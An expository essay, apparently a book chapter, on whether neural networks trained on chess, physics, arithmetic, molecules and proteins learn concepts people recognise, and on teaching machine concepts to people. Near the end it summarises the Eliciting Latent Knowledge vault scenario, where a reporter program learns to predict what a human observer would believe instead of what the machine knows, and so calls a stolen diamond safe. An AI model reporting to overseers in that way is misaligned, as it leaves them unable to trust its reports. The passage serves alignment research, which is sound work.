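Networks that learn from photographs, captions or articles may share concepts with people simply because people made their data. Systems that learn one subject without examples of what people do or say are closer to the chemists' system. Researchers have built such systems for games, physics, arithmetic and molecules, usually for other reasons, and then looked inside them for familiar concepts. KataGo's trouble with rings of stones shows that a program can play extremely well without a concept that amateurs have.

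In these cases, people still set the rules of a game, decide which quantities to measure and list the concepts to look for. Each of these choices can produce agreement that the subject matter didn't cause.

### Probes

Suppose the chemists want to know whether the four thousand numbers inside their system contain acidity. They take several thousand compounds of known acidity and fit a weight for each of the four thousand numbers, as researchers do when they predict a voxel's response from a network. The resulting formula is a probe. For a yes-or-no concept, such as "contains a metal," the probe is a small classifier instead. The chemists then test it on compounds that they left out of the fitting. The usual score is

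*r*² = 1 − (squared error of the probe) / (squared error of always guessing the average),

which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that does no better than guessing the average.

Like the connectors in stitching experiments, probes have to be simple, or they could learn the task by themselves. Even a simple probe's accuracy needs to be compared with a baseline, and *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews several. One is a probe on an untrained network, which often scores surprisingly well. Another, from Hewitt and Liang, is a probe trained on random labels, which it can only memorize. If a probe is right 90 percent of the time on the real labels and 70 percent on the random ones, only the 20-point difference is evidence that the network represents the property being probed.

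A successful probe shows that a network contains the information, but the network may not use it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) tested this with language networks. Probes recovered a property of the sentences well above chance even when it was random noise unrelated to the networks' task. Training can leave such information in place if it doesn't hurt performance.

Changing a concept's value to see whether the output changes is difficult when concepts are linked. In chess, for example, a queen shielding the king can't move off that line, so changing one fact about the position also changes others. Editing the network's numbers directly avoids this problem, but may put the network in a state that no real position produces.

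Probes also find only the concepts someone thought to look for. Suppose the system has 1,000 concepts, and the chemists probe for 100 of their own and find 90. They have learned that the system has most of the concepts on their list, but its other 910 could all be unfamiliar.

### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself, starting from random moves, and became far stronger than any person. Its neural network passes a position through 20 layers of 16,384 numbers each, then outputs an estimate of who will win and a list of promising moves. A search procedure uses both to look further ahead. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues probed every layer at many points during a million training steps.

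The team took most of their broad concepts from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program whose developers had written human knowledge into formulas for things like king safety and mobility (how freely the pieces can move). They added 116 narrower concepts, such as whether a player still has both bishops. They trained the probes on 100,000 positions from recorded human games, with a penalty for using many of the network's numbers at once. For comparison, they also ran probes on the raw board and on a random "concept."

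Probes could read many of the concepts from the network. Once it had trained for 64,000 steps, probes after the tenth layer predicted Stockfish's overall score for a position with an *r*² above 0.75. Probes could also tell whether the player could capture the opponent's queen and whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move. Detecting the checkmate threat requires the network to anticipate a reply. Accuracy for many concepts started to rise at about 32,000 steps.

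McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict the network's estimate of who was winning from a few human concepts. Material, meaning the pieces each side has left, was the first to become useful for the prediction, at about 16,000 training steps. King safety, threats and mobility followed from 32,000 steps. When the team used only piece counts, the value the network placed on each piece settled after about 128,000 steps, close to the values taught to beginners.

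The former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, a member of the team, gave a similar account before seeing any of these measurements. He looked at 100 games from each of three matches between versions at different stages of training. The version at 16,000 steps misjudged material, the one at 32,000 underestimated attacks on the king, and the one at 128,000 was better at judging which attacks would succeed.

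Probes did poorly on some concepts, though, and failed almost completely on a few, mostly ones about pawns, such as the number of pawns on squares of the same color as a player's bishop. McGrath and colleagues suspect that the penalty is part of the reason, since there are many pawns and information about them may be spread over many numbers. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a concept is missing.

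The team also used a second method that didn't start from human concepts. It broke each layer's activity into 36 recurring patterns, 720 in all. One pattern in the third layer counted how many enemy pieces could move to each square. But most patterns in the later layers, which are closest to the choice of move, remained unexplained.

In the positions where the probe rated White furthest above Stockfish's score, White could always take Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can ignore a capture in progress because its search follows the exchange to the end. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway, so its network has to take the capture into account. The two programs' concepts of a good position differ because they divide the work differently between evaluation and search.

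### What chess players and AlphaZero already share

*Natural Abstractions* cites AlphaZero as evidence that machines discover human concepts. It is good evidence, but chess is a favorable case. AlphaZero and human players have the same rules, board and goal, and AlphaZero receives the pieces already sorted by type. Both have to avoid checkmate, so both benefit from a concept of king safety. In the pixel game, by contrast, players with different goals had no reason to share concepts.

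The probing positions came from human games, where certain features occur together. McGrath and colleagues noticed that one of AlphaZero's internal numbers, which responded to a group of central pawns, also correlated with rooks in the corners, because this pawn arrangement occurs mainly in openings, before the rooks have moved. A probe could similarly detect a feature that occurs alongside a concept instead of the concept itself, and the team acknowledges that its method can't tell the two apart.

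A second training run gave very similar results for the concepts, but the runs differed in their preferred moves. After the Ruy Lopez opening, two of four runs gave about 90 percent of their preference to a knight move by Black, while the other two gave 86 and 89 percent to a pawn move. Both moves are sound according to chess theory. The world seems to determine the concepts more strongly than it determines the choice between two nearly equal moves.

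AlphaZero's order of discovery also differed from human history. Nearly all recorded games from before 1800 open with the king's pawn advancing two squares, and players broadened their choices over the following centuries. AlphaZero started out equally likely to play any of the 20 possible first moves, then narrowed its choices.

Later work addressed whether such networks use the information that probes find. Jenner and colleagues (2024) studied Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modeled on AlphaZero. In positions with one clearly best line of play, a probe predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92 percent accuracy. Altering the network's internal numbers for the squares involved in those future moves harmed its choice of the current move much more than altering those for other squares did, so at least this information affects play. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) addresses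 the same question by calculating how much the moves that each layer of Leela favors would raise or lower a concept such as king safety.

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a network that plays at grandmaster level without any search. It learned from Stockfish's judgments of positions in human games, so it isn't a restricted system. Probes for six strategic concepts, such as a well-placed knight that pawns can't chase away, reached about 85 percent accuracy in early layers but only 50 to 65 percent by layer 15 of 18. They draw a gloomier conclusion, that the later layers work in an alien way.

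McGrath and colleagues had seen a similar drop for threats and differences in material, and offered a milder explanation. A network may compute a concept halfway through, use it, and then discard it or store it in a form that a linear probe can't detect. If so, the chemists would have to look for acidity in the middle of their network, since the last layer might contain only its consequences.

Lomasov and colleagues also ran tests on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting positions and so makes memorized openings useless. With the best of three methods, probes trained on ordinary chess lost 4 to 11 points of accuracy. The researchers take this as a sign that the network memorized patterns. But the probes themselves may have learned patterns specific to ordinary positions, and the tests used only 40 Chess960 positions for each concept.

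Other researchers have searched AlphaZero and Leela without a prepared list of concepts. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) looked for planning concepts in Leela, and *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) extracted concepts from AlphaZero that grandmasters then studied.

### Variables for pendulums and planets

Physical systems don't follow human-made rules, but people still choose what to measure. In *Discovering Physical Concepts with Neural Networks* (2020), Iten and colleagues gave a network the directions of the Sun and Mars as seen from Earth and trained it to predict their directions at later dates. The network had to compress its description into two numbers, which depended on the angles of Earth and Mars around the Sun, as in Copernicus's system.

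The design of the network explains much of this success. Iten and colleagues required the two numbers to change by a constant amount at each step, and in their simulation the planets moved in circles at constant speed. The angles around the Sun change this way, but the directions seen from Earth do not. Blends of the two angles also change at a constant rate, and the network stored such blends, much like the blends of the steel gear's speed and temperature. An astronomer could recognize them because she already knew which angles to look for.

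Lemos and colleagues (2023) used a neural network to recover Newton's formula for gravity from about 30 years of real orbits of planets and moons. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* that the network had Newton's laws of motion built in. It had to find a force because its design described everything in terms of forces.

*Automated Discovery of Fundamental Variables Hidden in Experimental Data* (Chen et al., 2022) describes a method with much less prior knowledge built in. A network learned to predict the next frames in videos of moving objects. A second step estimated how many variables the network needed to describe the system's state, and a third compressed the description to that number. For a double pendulum, in which one arm hangs from the end of another, the estimate was about 4.7. The correct number is four, the angle and rotation speed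 of each arm.

The four variables were hard to identify, however. Two corresponded loosely to the angles of the arms, but the other two didn't match well with speeds, energies or any combination of these that the researchers tried. When they restarted the training, they got the same number of variables, but different ones.

The translation theorem allows this, since two sets of variables can carry the same information mixed in different ways, and accurate prediction doesn't favor either set. People prefer angles and speeds partly because each describes a single arm. The network received only pixels, and nothing in its training pushed it to keep the arms separate.

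Condensation would favor separate variables for the two arms if some questions concerned only one of them. Chen and colleagues trained the network only to predict the next frames, which always involve both arms. A system trained on many narrower questions might have represented the arms separately. This gives the chemists a reason to train on melting points, spectra and reaction rates as well as yields.

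### Orbits without Newton's law

Vafa and colleagues tested how much of the underlying physics a network learns by learning to predict accurately. They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a network of 109 million parameters to predict the planets' next positions. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an *r*² above 0.9999 on solar systems it hadn't seen.

The researchers gave the network a little training on a new task and watched how it generalized. They didn't rely on probes because many different descriptions of the state may be readable from the same network, and a probe can't show which one the network uses. If the network had organized what it learned around masses, positions and velocities, it should quickly learn any new quantity that depends simply on them, and it should give the same answer for two situations where they are the same. But it often gave similar answers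 for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

The most telling test used the force of gravity. Newton's law says that

*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. After further training on examples of the force, the network still predicted it poorly. Vafa and colleagues then had a program search for the formula that best described the network's predictions. It returned a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. All five were nonsense, and three didn't contain the distance at all.

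The data may explain part of this failure. A light planet and a heavy one follow nearly the same orbit around the same sun, so the orbit reveals almost nothing about the planet's mass, which Newton's formula requires. The sun's wobble would reveal it, but the network received positions rounded to about 0.014 of the distance from Earth to the Sun, and Jupiter moves our Sun by only about a third of that. In the same test, a comparison system that received the true masses recovered Newton's law. But missing masses don't explain why the network's formula left out the distance.

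In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trace some of the failure to how the network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own list of random starting numbers, so neighboring bins started out as unrelated as distant ones. Even after training on 20 billion binned coordinates, the network's map of space was rough, and a probe for the coordinate reached an *r*² of only 0.86. A network with a poor map can't reliably compute distances, or the gravity that depends on them.

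Liu and colleagues then used simpler data, with one planet per sun and every sun equally strong. They gave the network exact coordinates and added a little noise to them during training to keep small errors from building up. They also varied how many past positions the network could see. The table gives the best *r*² that linear probes reached for Newton's concepts (the force on the planet) and Kepler's (the size, shape and orientation of its elliptical orbit).

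| Past positions available | Force | Ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network given 100 past positions also predicted better than the one given two. Fitting an ellipse to that many positions averages out the noise, while two positions allow only a local calculation. With the same planets, design and goal, the networks learned either Kepler's concepts or Newton's, depending on how many past positions they received. This supports the claim that a learner's circumstances determine which concepts it learns, although people recognize both sets.

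The definition of a natural latent favors Kepler's description here, though many physicists would call Newton's deeper because it also covers comets, tides and spacecraft. Two stretches of one orbit share the same ellipse, and either stretch reveals it, while the force changes from moment to moment. The law behind the force is common to all the orbits, but it never varied in the data, so it has zero entropy and no natural latent can contain it. A learner would have a statistical reason to represent the law separately only if gravity in the data were sometimes stronger or weaker, or followed another law.

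Another limit, Liu and colleagues note, is that they found force and ellipses because they knew to probe for them. The chemists would need a way to search the network for simple relations without already knowing the answer.

Vafa and colleagues found a similar gap in the board game Othello. Networks trained on lists of moves named a legal next move at least about 90 percent of the time. But on new tasks, they tended to treat different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. When one network reconstructed the board, it often placed pieces wrongly but still got the set of legal moves right. The training required only plausible next moves, and for that the set of legal moves works as well as the full board and is a smaller summary. The network's concept was efficient, but narrower than a player's concept of the board.

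### Arithmetic with every answer listed

Small mathematical tasks avoid disputes about measurement, because researchers can list every possible input and inspect every number in the network. One popular task is addition on a clock with 113 hours, where 100 + 20 gives 7 and there are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums. The network receives each hour as an arbitrary label, so nothing in its input indicates that 5 comes after 4.

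Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, took such a network apart. Training had placed the 113 numbers around a circle, so that the number *a* sits at the angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113 and *k* is a whole number called the frequency. The network then combined the two angles with an identity from school trigonometry:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*).

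For each possible answer *c*, the network computed cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is exactly 1 when *c* is correct. On a single circle, the closest wrong answer gets 0.998, so the network added up the results from several circles with different frequencies. A wrong answer that comes close on one circle falls well short on others.

Hardly anyone does modular addition this way. A person adds the numbers and subtracts 113 if the total is 113 or more. People with the right training could still understand the network's method, because mathematicians have used the same circles for two centuries.

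Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, called the trigonometric method the clock and found a second method, the pizza, in which a network averages the two points on the circle. The midpoint lies in the direction halfway between them, at *w*(*a* + *b*)/2, which is enough to identify the sum. But the midpoint of two opposite points is the center of the circle, which has no direction, so the network has to rely on its other circles for those sums. Modest changes to the network's design switched it from one method to the other, and some networks combined methods. This looked like a clear case of learners solving the same problem with different concepts.

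McCracken and colleagues (2025) disagree. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, they argue that the clock and the pizza are versions of one procedure, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem shows how a few remainders can together identify a number. For example, 8 is the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and of 3 when divided by 5. Since 113 is prime, its numbers can't be sorted into exact classes by remainder in this way, but each circle sorts them into approximate classes. The network combines a few circles to narrow the possibilities to a single answer.

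Whether two networks share an algorithm thus depends on how closely we compare them. All correct methods are the same at a coarse enough level, so a claim that networks share one needs to rule some methods out. The claim here excludes methods like adding and subtracting 113, and it predicts that the number of circles a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the size of the clock. McCracken and colleagues tested this prediction and report that it holds, including in networks with several layers.

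The individual circles fit the natural abstraction hypothesis unusually well. A clock of 113 hours has 56 different frequencies, so the set of possible concepts is discrete. Every network uses a small subset of them, but these subsets overlap little. If two networks each used five frequencies chosen at random, they would share fewer than one on average. Their users could translate between them only because they knew all 56 frequencies.

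In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) found the same pattern in a larger family of tasks. They trained networks to combine the elements of a group, a set of operations in which doing one after another always has the same effect as a single operation in the set. One example is the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. Mathematicians can represent each rearrangement as a matrix, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined rearrangement. For five objects there are seven basic ways to do this, with matrices from 1 by 1 to 6 by 6. According to Chughtai and colleagues, the networks learn some of these seven, multiply the matrices and pick the answer that fits best.

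The networks that Chughtai and colleagues trained all drew on the same short list, but which items each network learned, and in what order, was arbitrary. Both differed even between networks with the same design that received the same data in the same order. The researchers call the evidence for universality mixed.

Other researchers have since disputed their account of the method. Stander and colleagues studied networks trained on the same kind of task and concluded that the networks sort the rearrangements into classes, without multiplying matrices. Wu and colleagues (2024) found both accounts incomplete and combined parts of each into a new one, which let them prove that 45 percent of their networks for five objects were at least 95 percent accurate. The earlier accounts gave no useful guarantee. The first two teams gave different explanations of small networks with only 14,400 possible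 inputs, and each had tests to support its explanation. The chemists should expect more disagreement about a network that handles millions of compounds.

People chose very little in these experiments besides the task and a penalty on large internal numbers, without which such networks tend to keep memorizing sums. The circles and matrices therefore come from the mathematics. But clocks and groups have an exact structure that allows only a few possible concepts, and few natural subjects have such a structure.

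### Molecules, materials and proteins

Of existing systems, models of real molecules and materials are the most similar to the chemists' system. In *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, Edamadaka and colleagues (2025) compared nearly sixty of them. Some models took molecules as strings of letters, others as diagrams of atoms and bonds or as positions of atoms in space, and some took only protein sequences. Their representations of the same substances were very similar, even when the models were trained on different collections of molecules. Among models that predict the forces between atoms, the better ones were also more alike, as the Platonic representation hypothesis predicts. The evidence from other subjects is more mixed. The predictors that Li and colleagues trained on simulated environments also grew more alike, but partly independently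 of how well they planned.

The agreement among models of matter held mainly for substances similar to those in their training data. For very different structures, nearly all the models produced crude representations that barely distinguished one structure from another. These representations were still similar across models because they had all lost the same information. A high similarity score on unusual compounds, which interest chemists most, could therefore result from information that all the models are missing.

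People have shaped these models through the training data. A diagram of atoms and bonds contains the concept of a bond, and the strings of letters follow a notation that chemists devised. Most models that use atomic positions learn from energies computed with the same family of approximations to quantum mechanics, so similarities between these models may reflect the approximations' errors as well as the properties of matter. The training collections also contain substances that someone found worth making or calculating. Models trained on strings, diagrams and positions form similar representations, which shows that the input format isn't decisive, but the similarity could come from nature, the shared calculations, or both.

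An earlier study, *Learning Atoms for Materials Discovery* (2018), relied on fewer of these choices. Zhou and colleagues gave a program only a list of known compounds and their formulas. The program described each element by what it combines with, and elements from the same column of the periodic table got similar descriptions. Chemists had arranged the table partly by the same evidence, since elements in one column form similar compounds. The program and the chemists therefore found the same concept in some of the same facts, though the list consisted of compounds that chemists had already made or recorded.

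ESM-2, a network from Meta, learned by filling in missing amino acids, the units that make up a protein chain, in the sequences of natural proteins. *InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2025) analyzed it with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each representation as a combination of a few features from a large stock. Up to 2,548 features in a layer matched known biology, covering up to 143 concepts such as binding sites and common structural motifs. By comparison, at most 46 of the single numbers in a layer of ESM-2 matched known biology, and they covered 15 concepts. The network appears to store most of its biological concepts as combinations of numbers, which someone has to separate before a biologist can read them.

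ESM-2 was trained on protein sequences, not biology texts, so these matches support the hypothesis. Mutations at a binding site often stop a protein from working, and natural selection removes them. The site therefore varies less than its surroundings, and recognizing it helps a network predict missing amino acids. Biologists look for binding sites because they matter to the cell, which is also why these sites vary less.

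Several choices affect how much the matches prove. Simon and Zou compared the features with a database of concepts that biologists had annotated, so they could count only agreement with known biology. The researchers also choose how many features to extract, and extracting more may split one concept into many. With thousands of features for about a hundred concepts, the network's categories don't match the biologists' one to one. In language models, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that two sparse autoencoders, identical except for their random starting values, shared only 30 percent of their features in one large test. If the same is true of protein networks, some of the features come from the autoencoder rather than the network.

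Simon and Zou went beyond matching features to names by raising the value of certain features, which changed the sequences the network produced. The network therefore uses at least some of its features. They also found consistent features that no annotation covers, which may reflect new biology or be of no interest. They gave a language model examples of these features and asked it to describe them. As with a dictionary trained on the chemical literature, the model trained on human text was separate from the protein network, but its descriptions could still mislead readers. A biologist would have to test each description on proteins that the language model hadn't been given.

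## Experiments in teaching machine concepts to people

Suppose the chemists' system represents acidity and a dozen other properties that chemists would recognize, and uses them to choose catalysts. The chemists still see only four thousand numbers. Someone has to find the combination of numbers that corresponds to each concept, name it or show examples of it, and decide which concepts to mention and in what order. Researchers have rarely tested these steps on people. In the most direct test, they took concepts from AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, and taught them to four of the world's best players.

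### Chess concepts for grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. They started from the program's choices, because a probe can only find concepts that someone has already named. They assumed that the network stores a concept as a list of weights *v* on the numbers in one layer.

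AlphaZero's search explores many ways a position could continue and settles on one. The team took the line of play it chose and a line it rejected, and recorded the layer's numbers at each step *t* of both, *z*⁺ₜ for the chosen line and *z*⁻ₜ for the rejected one. A computer then searched for the weights with the smallest total size for which

*v* · *z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ₜ at every step *t*.

Suppose a layer has three numbers, and the chosen line is always 4 higher than the rejected line on the second number and 3 lower on the third. A positive weight on the second number alone satisfies the condition, but a positive weight on the third alone doesn't. Each additional rejected line adds conditions, so fewer weights fit. For plans that work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece, the team reversed the inequality.

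The researchers searched two late layers of AlphaZero's network. In these layers, positions from AlphaZero's games varied along a slightly larger number of independent dimensions than positions from grandmasters' games (8,269 compared with 7,857 in one layer). To find concepts that AlphaZero learned late in training, they used positions where two versions of the program preferred different moves. The versions were 75 rating points apart, so the stronger one would score about 61 percent against the other.

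This produced many candidates, and two filters reduced their number. One tested whether a concept could be taught to another network. For each concept, the team collected positions in which AlphaZero's plan fit the weights. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20 percent of these positions. The team trained the student to copy the final version's moves in some of the positions and tested it on the others. Students trained on a concept's positions improved faster on that concept than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Fifty passes through a small set of positions improved a student as much as 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary training would have. This filter removed 97.6 percent of the candidates.

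The other filter tested for novelty. The team rebuilt each concept's weights from patterns in AlphaZero's games and, separately, from patterns in human games. They kept the concept only if AlphaZero's patterns gave a closer match, however many patterns they used. This removed 27.1 percent of the remaining concepts, so about 175 of every 10,000 candidates would pass both filters.

The teachability filter used no human model, since both teacher and student were chess networks that had learned from self-play. But the student has the same design as its teacher, so a concept it learns easily may still be hard for a person. An earlier version of the study, *Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2023), acknowledges that teaching a network may differ from teaching people. Nobody tried to teach the players any concepts that the teachability filter had rejected, so it's unknown whether the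 filter favors concepts that people find easier. The novelty filter did use records of human play, but only after AlphaZero's training was over. It measures what turns up in games, so it may count a plan as new when grandmasters understand it but rarely get to play it.

All four players had won a world championship title of some kind. Each received three or four concepts, different from the other players' concepts. They first solved puzzles without help, then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's preferred lines, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Each phase had four puzzles per concept. The researchers did not name the concepts or explain them in words.

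| Player | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

One puzzle shows the difficulty the players faced. The grandmaster put White's bishop on a natural central square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, inviting Black to chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The only difference is that a black pawn has moved one square, but this weakens Black's king so much that White can later give up the queen (9 points by the usual count) for a knight and a bishop (6 points together). Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice loses.

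### What four players can establish

Chance probably doesn't explain the whole improvement, but it isn't ruled out. The players did better on 8 of the 13 concepts, the same on 3 and worse on 2. If studying had no effect and gains were as likely as losses, 8 or more of the 10 changes would be gains about 5 percent of the time. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but their counts don't seem to allow an error that small. Eight gains, three ties and two losses with a net gain of 11 puzzles imply a standard error of at least 0.3 across concepts. The average gain is then at most 2.7 times its standard error, which is reasonable evidence of an improvement but much weaker than the published standard error suggests.

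The cause of the improvement is less clear. The players may have learned the particular concepts, or they may have learned that AlphaZero's answer is often a quiet move that looks unnatural, which would help with any of its puzzles. The team acknowledges this but argues that players of this strength already look for surprising moves. That is plausible, but a control could have tested it. The researchers compared their student networks with students that saw random positions, but they had no such comparison for people. They could also have tested each player on puzzles from another player's concepts. If those scores had risen as much, the players would have learned AlphaZero's general style.

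The experiment counted a puzzle as solved if the player chose AlphaZero's move, so the scores measure agreement with AlphaZero. This is a good standard in chess, where AlphaZero is much stronger than any person. Under the same standard in Go, players would get credit for copying a mistake in positions that KataGo misjudges, such as those with rings of stones.

The result is only modest evidence that people can learn a natural abstraction they lack, because the teachability filter had already removed most of the candidates and the pupils were among the few people best prepared to learn the rest. The team expects that weaker players might need to be taught differently.

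The players also studied concepts that no one could state precisely. In another puzzle for the same concept as the bishop maneuver, White makes a quiet queen move and several moves later sacrifices a pawn in front of its own king. The researchers say it's not clear exactly what the two puzzles have in common. They suggest that the concept involves exploiting an opponent's weaknesses for long-term and preventive aims, which would describe many chess plans. Yet the player who studied the concept went from solving none of its four puzzles to solving two.

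Learning a concept this way might make chemists better at picking the next catalyst. They still couldn't predict whether the reaction would run in a hotter factory unless their examples had included hot mixtures.

### New words for machine concepts

Chess players have words such as "fork" and "pin" for patterns they often discuss, and they could coin one for the bishop maneuver. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that researchers should generally coin new words for machine concepts. They assume that people and machines have different concepts, even where the concepts seem to match. In 2017, OpenAI researchers found a single number inside a network that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it a sentiment neuron. The familiar word suggests that the number represents what people mean by sentiment. A new word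 would remind researchers that they still have to find out what the number represents. It would have helped the chemists if they had labeled a number "acidity" when it was really tracking one supplier's impurity.

They also argue that words that survive tend to have a useful level of detail. Nobody has a word for the exact arrangement of chairs around a particular table because it would rarely apply, and a word that applied to everything would convey nothing. Words also combine, as "house" does in "houseboat" and "courthouse," so a new word lets people say things its inventors didn't plan.

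Hewitt and his coauthors respond to the objection that larger networks will come to share our concepts anyway. They argue that altered inputs will probably keep misleading networks, and that machines with superhuman abilities will widen the gap because they can do things people don't yet know how to do. KataGo supports the point about altered inputs. But a wider gap in vocabulary doesn't mean that people can't learn the concepts. Their main example of machine concepts that people lack is the chess study, on which Kim also worked, and the players in it seem to have learned some of those concepts. The natural abstraction hypothesis also predicts that people can learn such concepts.

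Another objection is that a longer description in existing words would be enough. The paper largely concedes this and replies that long descriptions are cumbersome and hard to combine. So it argues only that new words are more convenient than existing ones, a weaker claim than its title makes. That convenience can still matter a lot if people need to refer to a concept hundreds of times.

The demonstrations use Gemma, a language model from Google. A language model turns each word into a list of numbers before processing it. The researchers added a new word to Gemma and adjusted only that word's list, using pairs of better and worse answers. Because the rest of the model is unchanged, Gemma behaves exactly as before when the word is absent.

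Researchers trained one word to make Gemma obey requests for long answers. The word greatly increased the share of answers that met the length limits in their test, which was zero without it. They trained another word to call for varied answers, and tested it by asking Gemma to guess a number from 1 to 9. Random guessing finds the right number within ten tries 69 percent of the time. Without the new word, Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so it found the number only about 20 percent of the time even with 100 tries. The word made its guesses far more varied.

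Both of those words carry a human concept into a machine, but the chemists need to carry a machine's concept to people, as the third demonstration did. The researchers had Gemma score its own answers and trained a word to stand for whatever it scored highly. When they asked for an answer that was extremely good in this sense, Gemma wrote effusive recipes for tiramisu. When they asked for one that was extremely not good, it refused, saying that cooking can be hazardous. Gemma gave these answers average scores of 3.8 and 3.2 out of 5, respectively, so the word captured some of its preferences. But people learned what the word meant by reading the answers, and nobody measured how well they had learned it.

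### Descriptions that work only on machines

Because a language model can write, researchers can ask it what a new word means. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) did this with seven words trained to produce behaviors such as short answers, flattery and wrong answers. They then replaced each word in the prompt with the model's description of it. If the model behaved the same way, the description had captured at least part of the word's meaning.

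The researchers measured how far each prompt moved the model from its normal behavior toward the behavior in the training examples. The new words covered 92 percent of the distance on average, and the model's descriptions of them covered 83 percent. Some descriptions did much worse. A word that made the model overuse "like" covered 103 percent of the distance, but its description covered only 32 percent. Even the best single-word synonyms averaged only 39 percent.

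The researchers trained a word to produce one-sentence answers, then asked Gemma for synonyms. The list included "lack." When they asked Gemma for "a lack answer," the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. In Gemini-2.5-Flash, another Google model, the median fell from 37 sentences to 4. No English speaker would guess that "lack" means "brief," but both models treated it that way. The researchers call such words machine-only synonyms.

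A description can therefore pass a test on machines and still mislead people. Similarly, several networks respond to faint image patterns that people overlook. But the two models come from one company and may have learned from similar data, so the example doesn't show that machines in general share this meaning.

The chemistry system cannot describe its concepts in words. The chemists could still coin a word for one of them and link it to a list of compounds, much as Schut and colleagues linked each chess concept to a set of puzzles.

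### Where a human model can return

Developers can exclude information about people from the training data but let it in later. How much harm this does depends on which program receives the information and whether anyone trains that program to please its readers.

Information about people enters the system most directly through its training data, because the choice of compounds to measure reflects what industry and medicine wanted. This information reveals little about how a chemist judges an argument.

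People also decide which concepts to look for. McGrath and colleagues probed AlphaZero for concepts that chess programmers had already written into formulas. The chess study with human players used no such list, but its researchers still drew on catalogued openings, removed trivial positions by hand and shortened the lines that the players saw. All of this happened after AlphaZero's training, so AlphaZero itself acquired no information about people. However, the researchers may have overlooked whatever they considered trivial. The problem would be worse if developers retrained a system until their probes succeeded, because training would then push human categories into it.

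The program that matches concepts to words carries a more serious risk, which Christiano, Cotra and Xu described in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), a report from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. They imagine a machine that guards a diamond in a vault, which people watch through a camera. The developers train a second program to answer questions about the vault from the machine's internal numbers, using cases where people know the answers. The program may learn to translate the numbers, or it may learn to predict what a person watching the camera would believe. Both methods give the same answers throughout training, but they differ when a thief puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. A translator would report the theft if the machine's numbers reflected it, while a program that predicts beliefs would report that the diamond is safe.

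Suppose the chemists label 5,000 compounds as acidic or not by their own judgment, then fit a formula that predicts the labels from the system's four thousand numbers. A simple formula is too small to contain a model of a chemist's mind, and the restricted system's numbers contain little about chemists, so the problem is much smaller than in the vault. But if chemists consistently overrate the acidity of compounds with a certain group of atoms, the formula can learn the same error. Its predictions would then match what chemists believe, even though it doesn't model their thinking.

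### Matching by shared examples

The chemists could take their labels from an instrument instead. The formula might then learn to predict the instrument's readings, including its errors. A glass electrode, the usual tool for measuring acidity, gives too low a pH in strongly alkaline solutions that contain a lot of sodium. The formula could pick up that error, and the chemists could catch it by measuring some samples with a method that has different errors. An instrument's errors are less of a problem than a reader's, because the training doesn't reward the formula for convincing anyone.

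Instruments help only with concepts that chemists already measure. For a concept without a name, the chemist would have to work out the rule from the system's lists of examples and counterexamples. She can test her rule by sorting 20 new compounds. If half of them fall under the concept and she is guessing at random, she will get 15 or more right about 2 percent of the time. This test doesn't need a model of people, since only the chemist has to adapt.

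The chess study is the best evidence that people can learn from examples, but it also suggests that they will sometimes fail. The later tests of new words show that success also depends on the learner. Ten examples in the prompt taught Gemini-2.5-Pro a concept quite well, but the much smaller Gemma did far worse with examples than with a trained word. Examples also leave some cases undecided, so a chemist who sorts all 20 compounds correctly may still disagree with the system about compounds unlike any of them.

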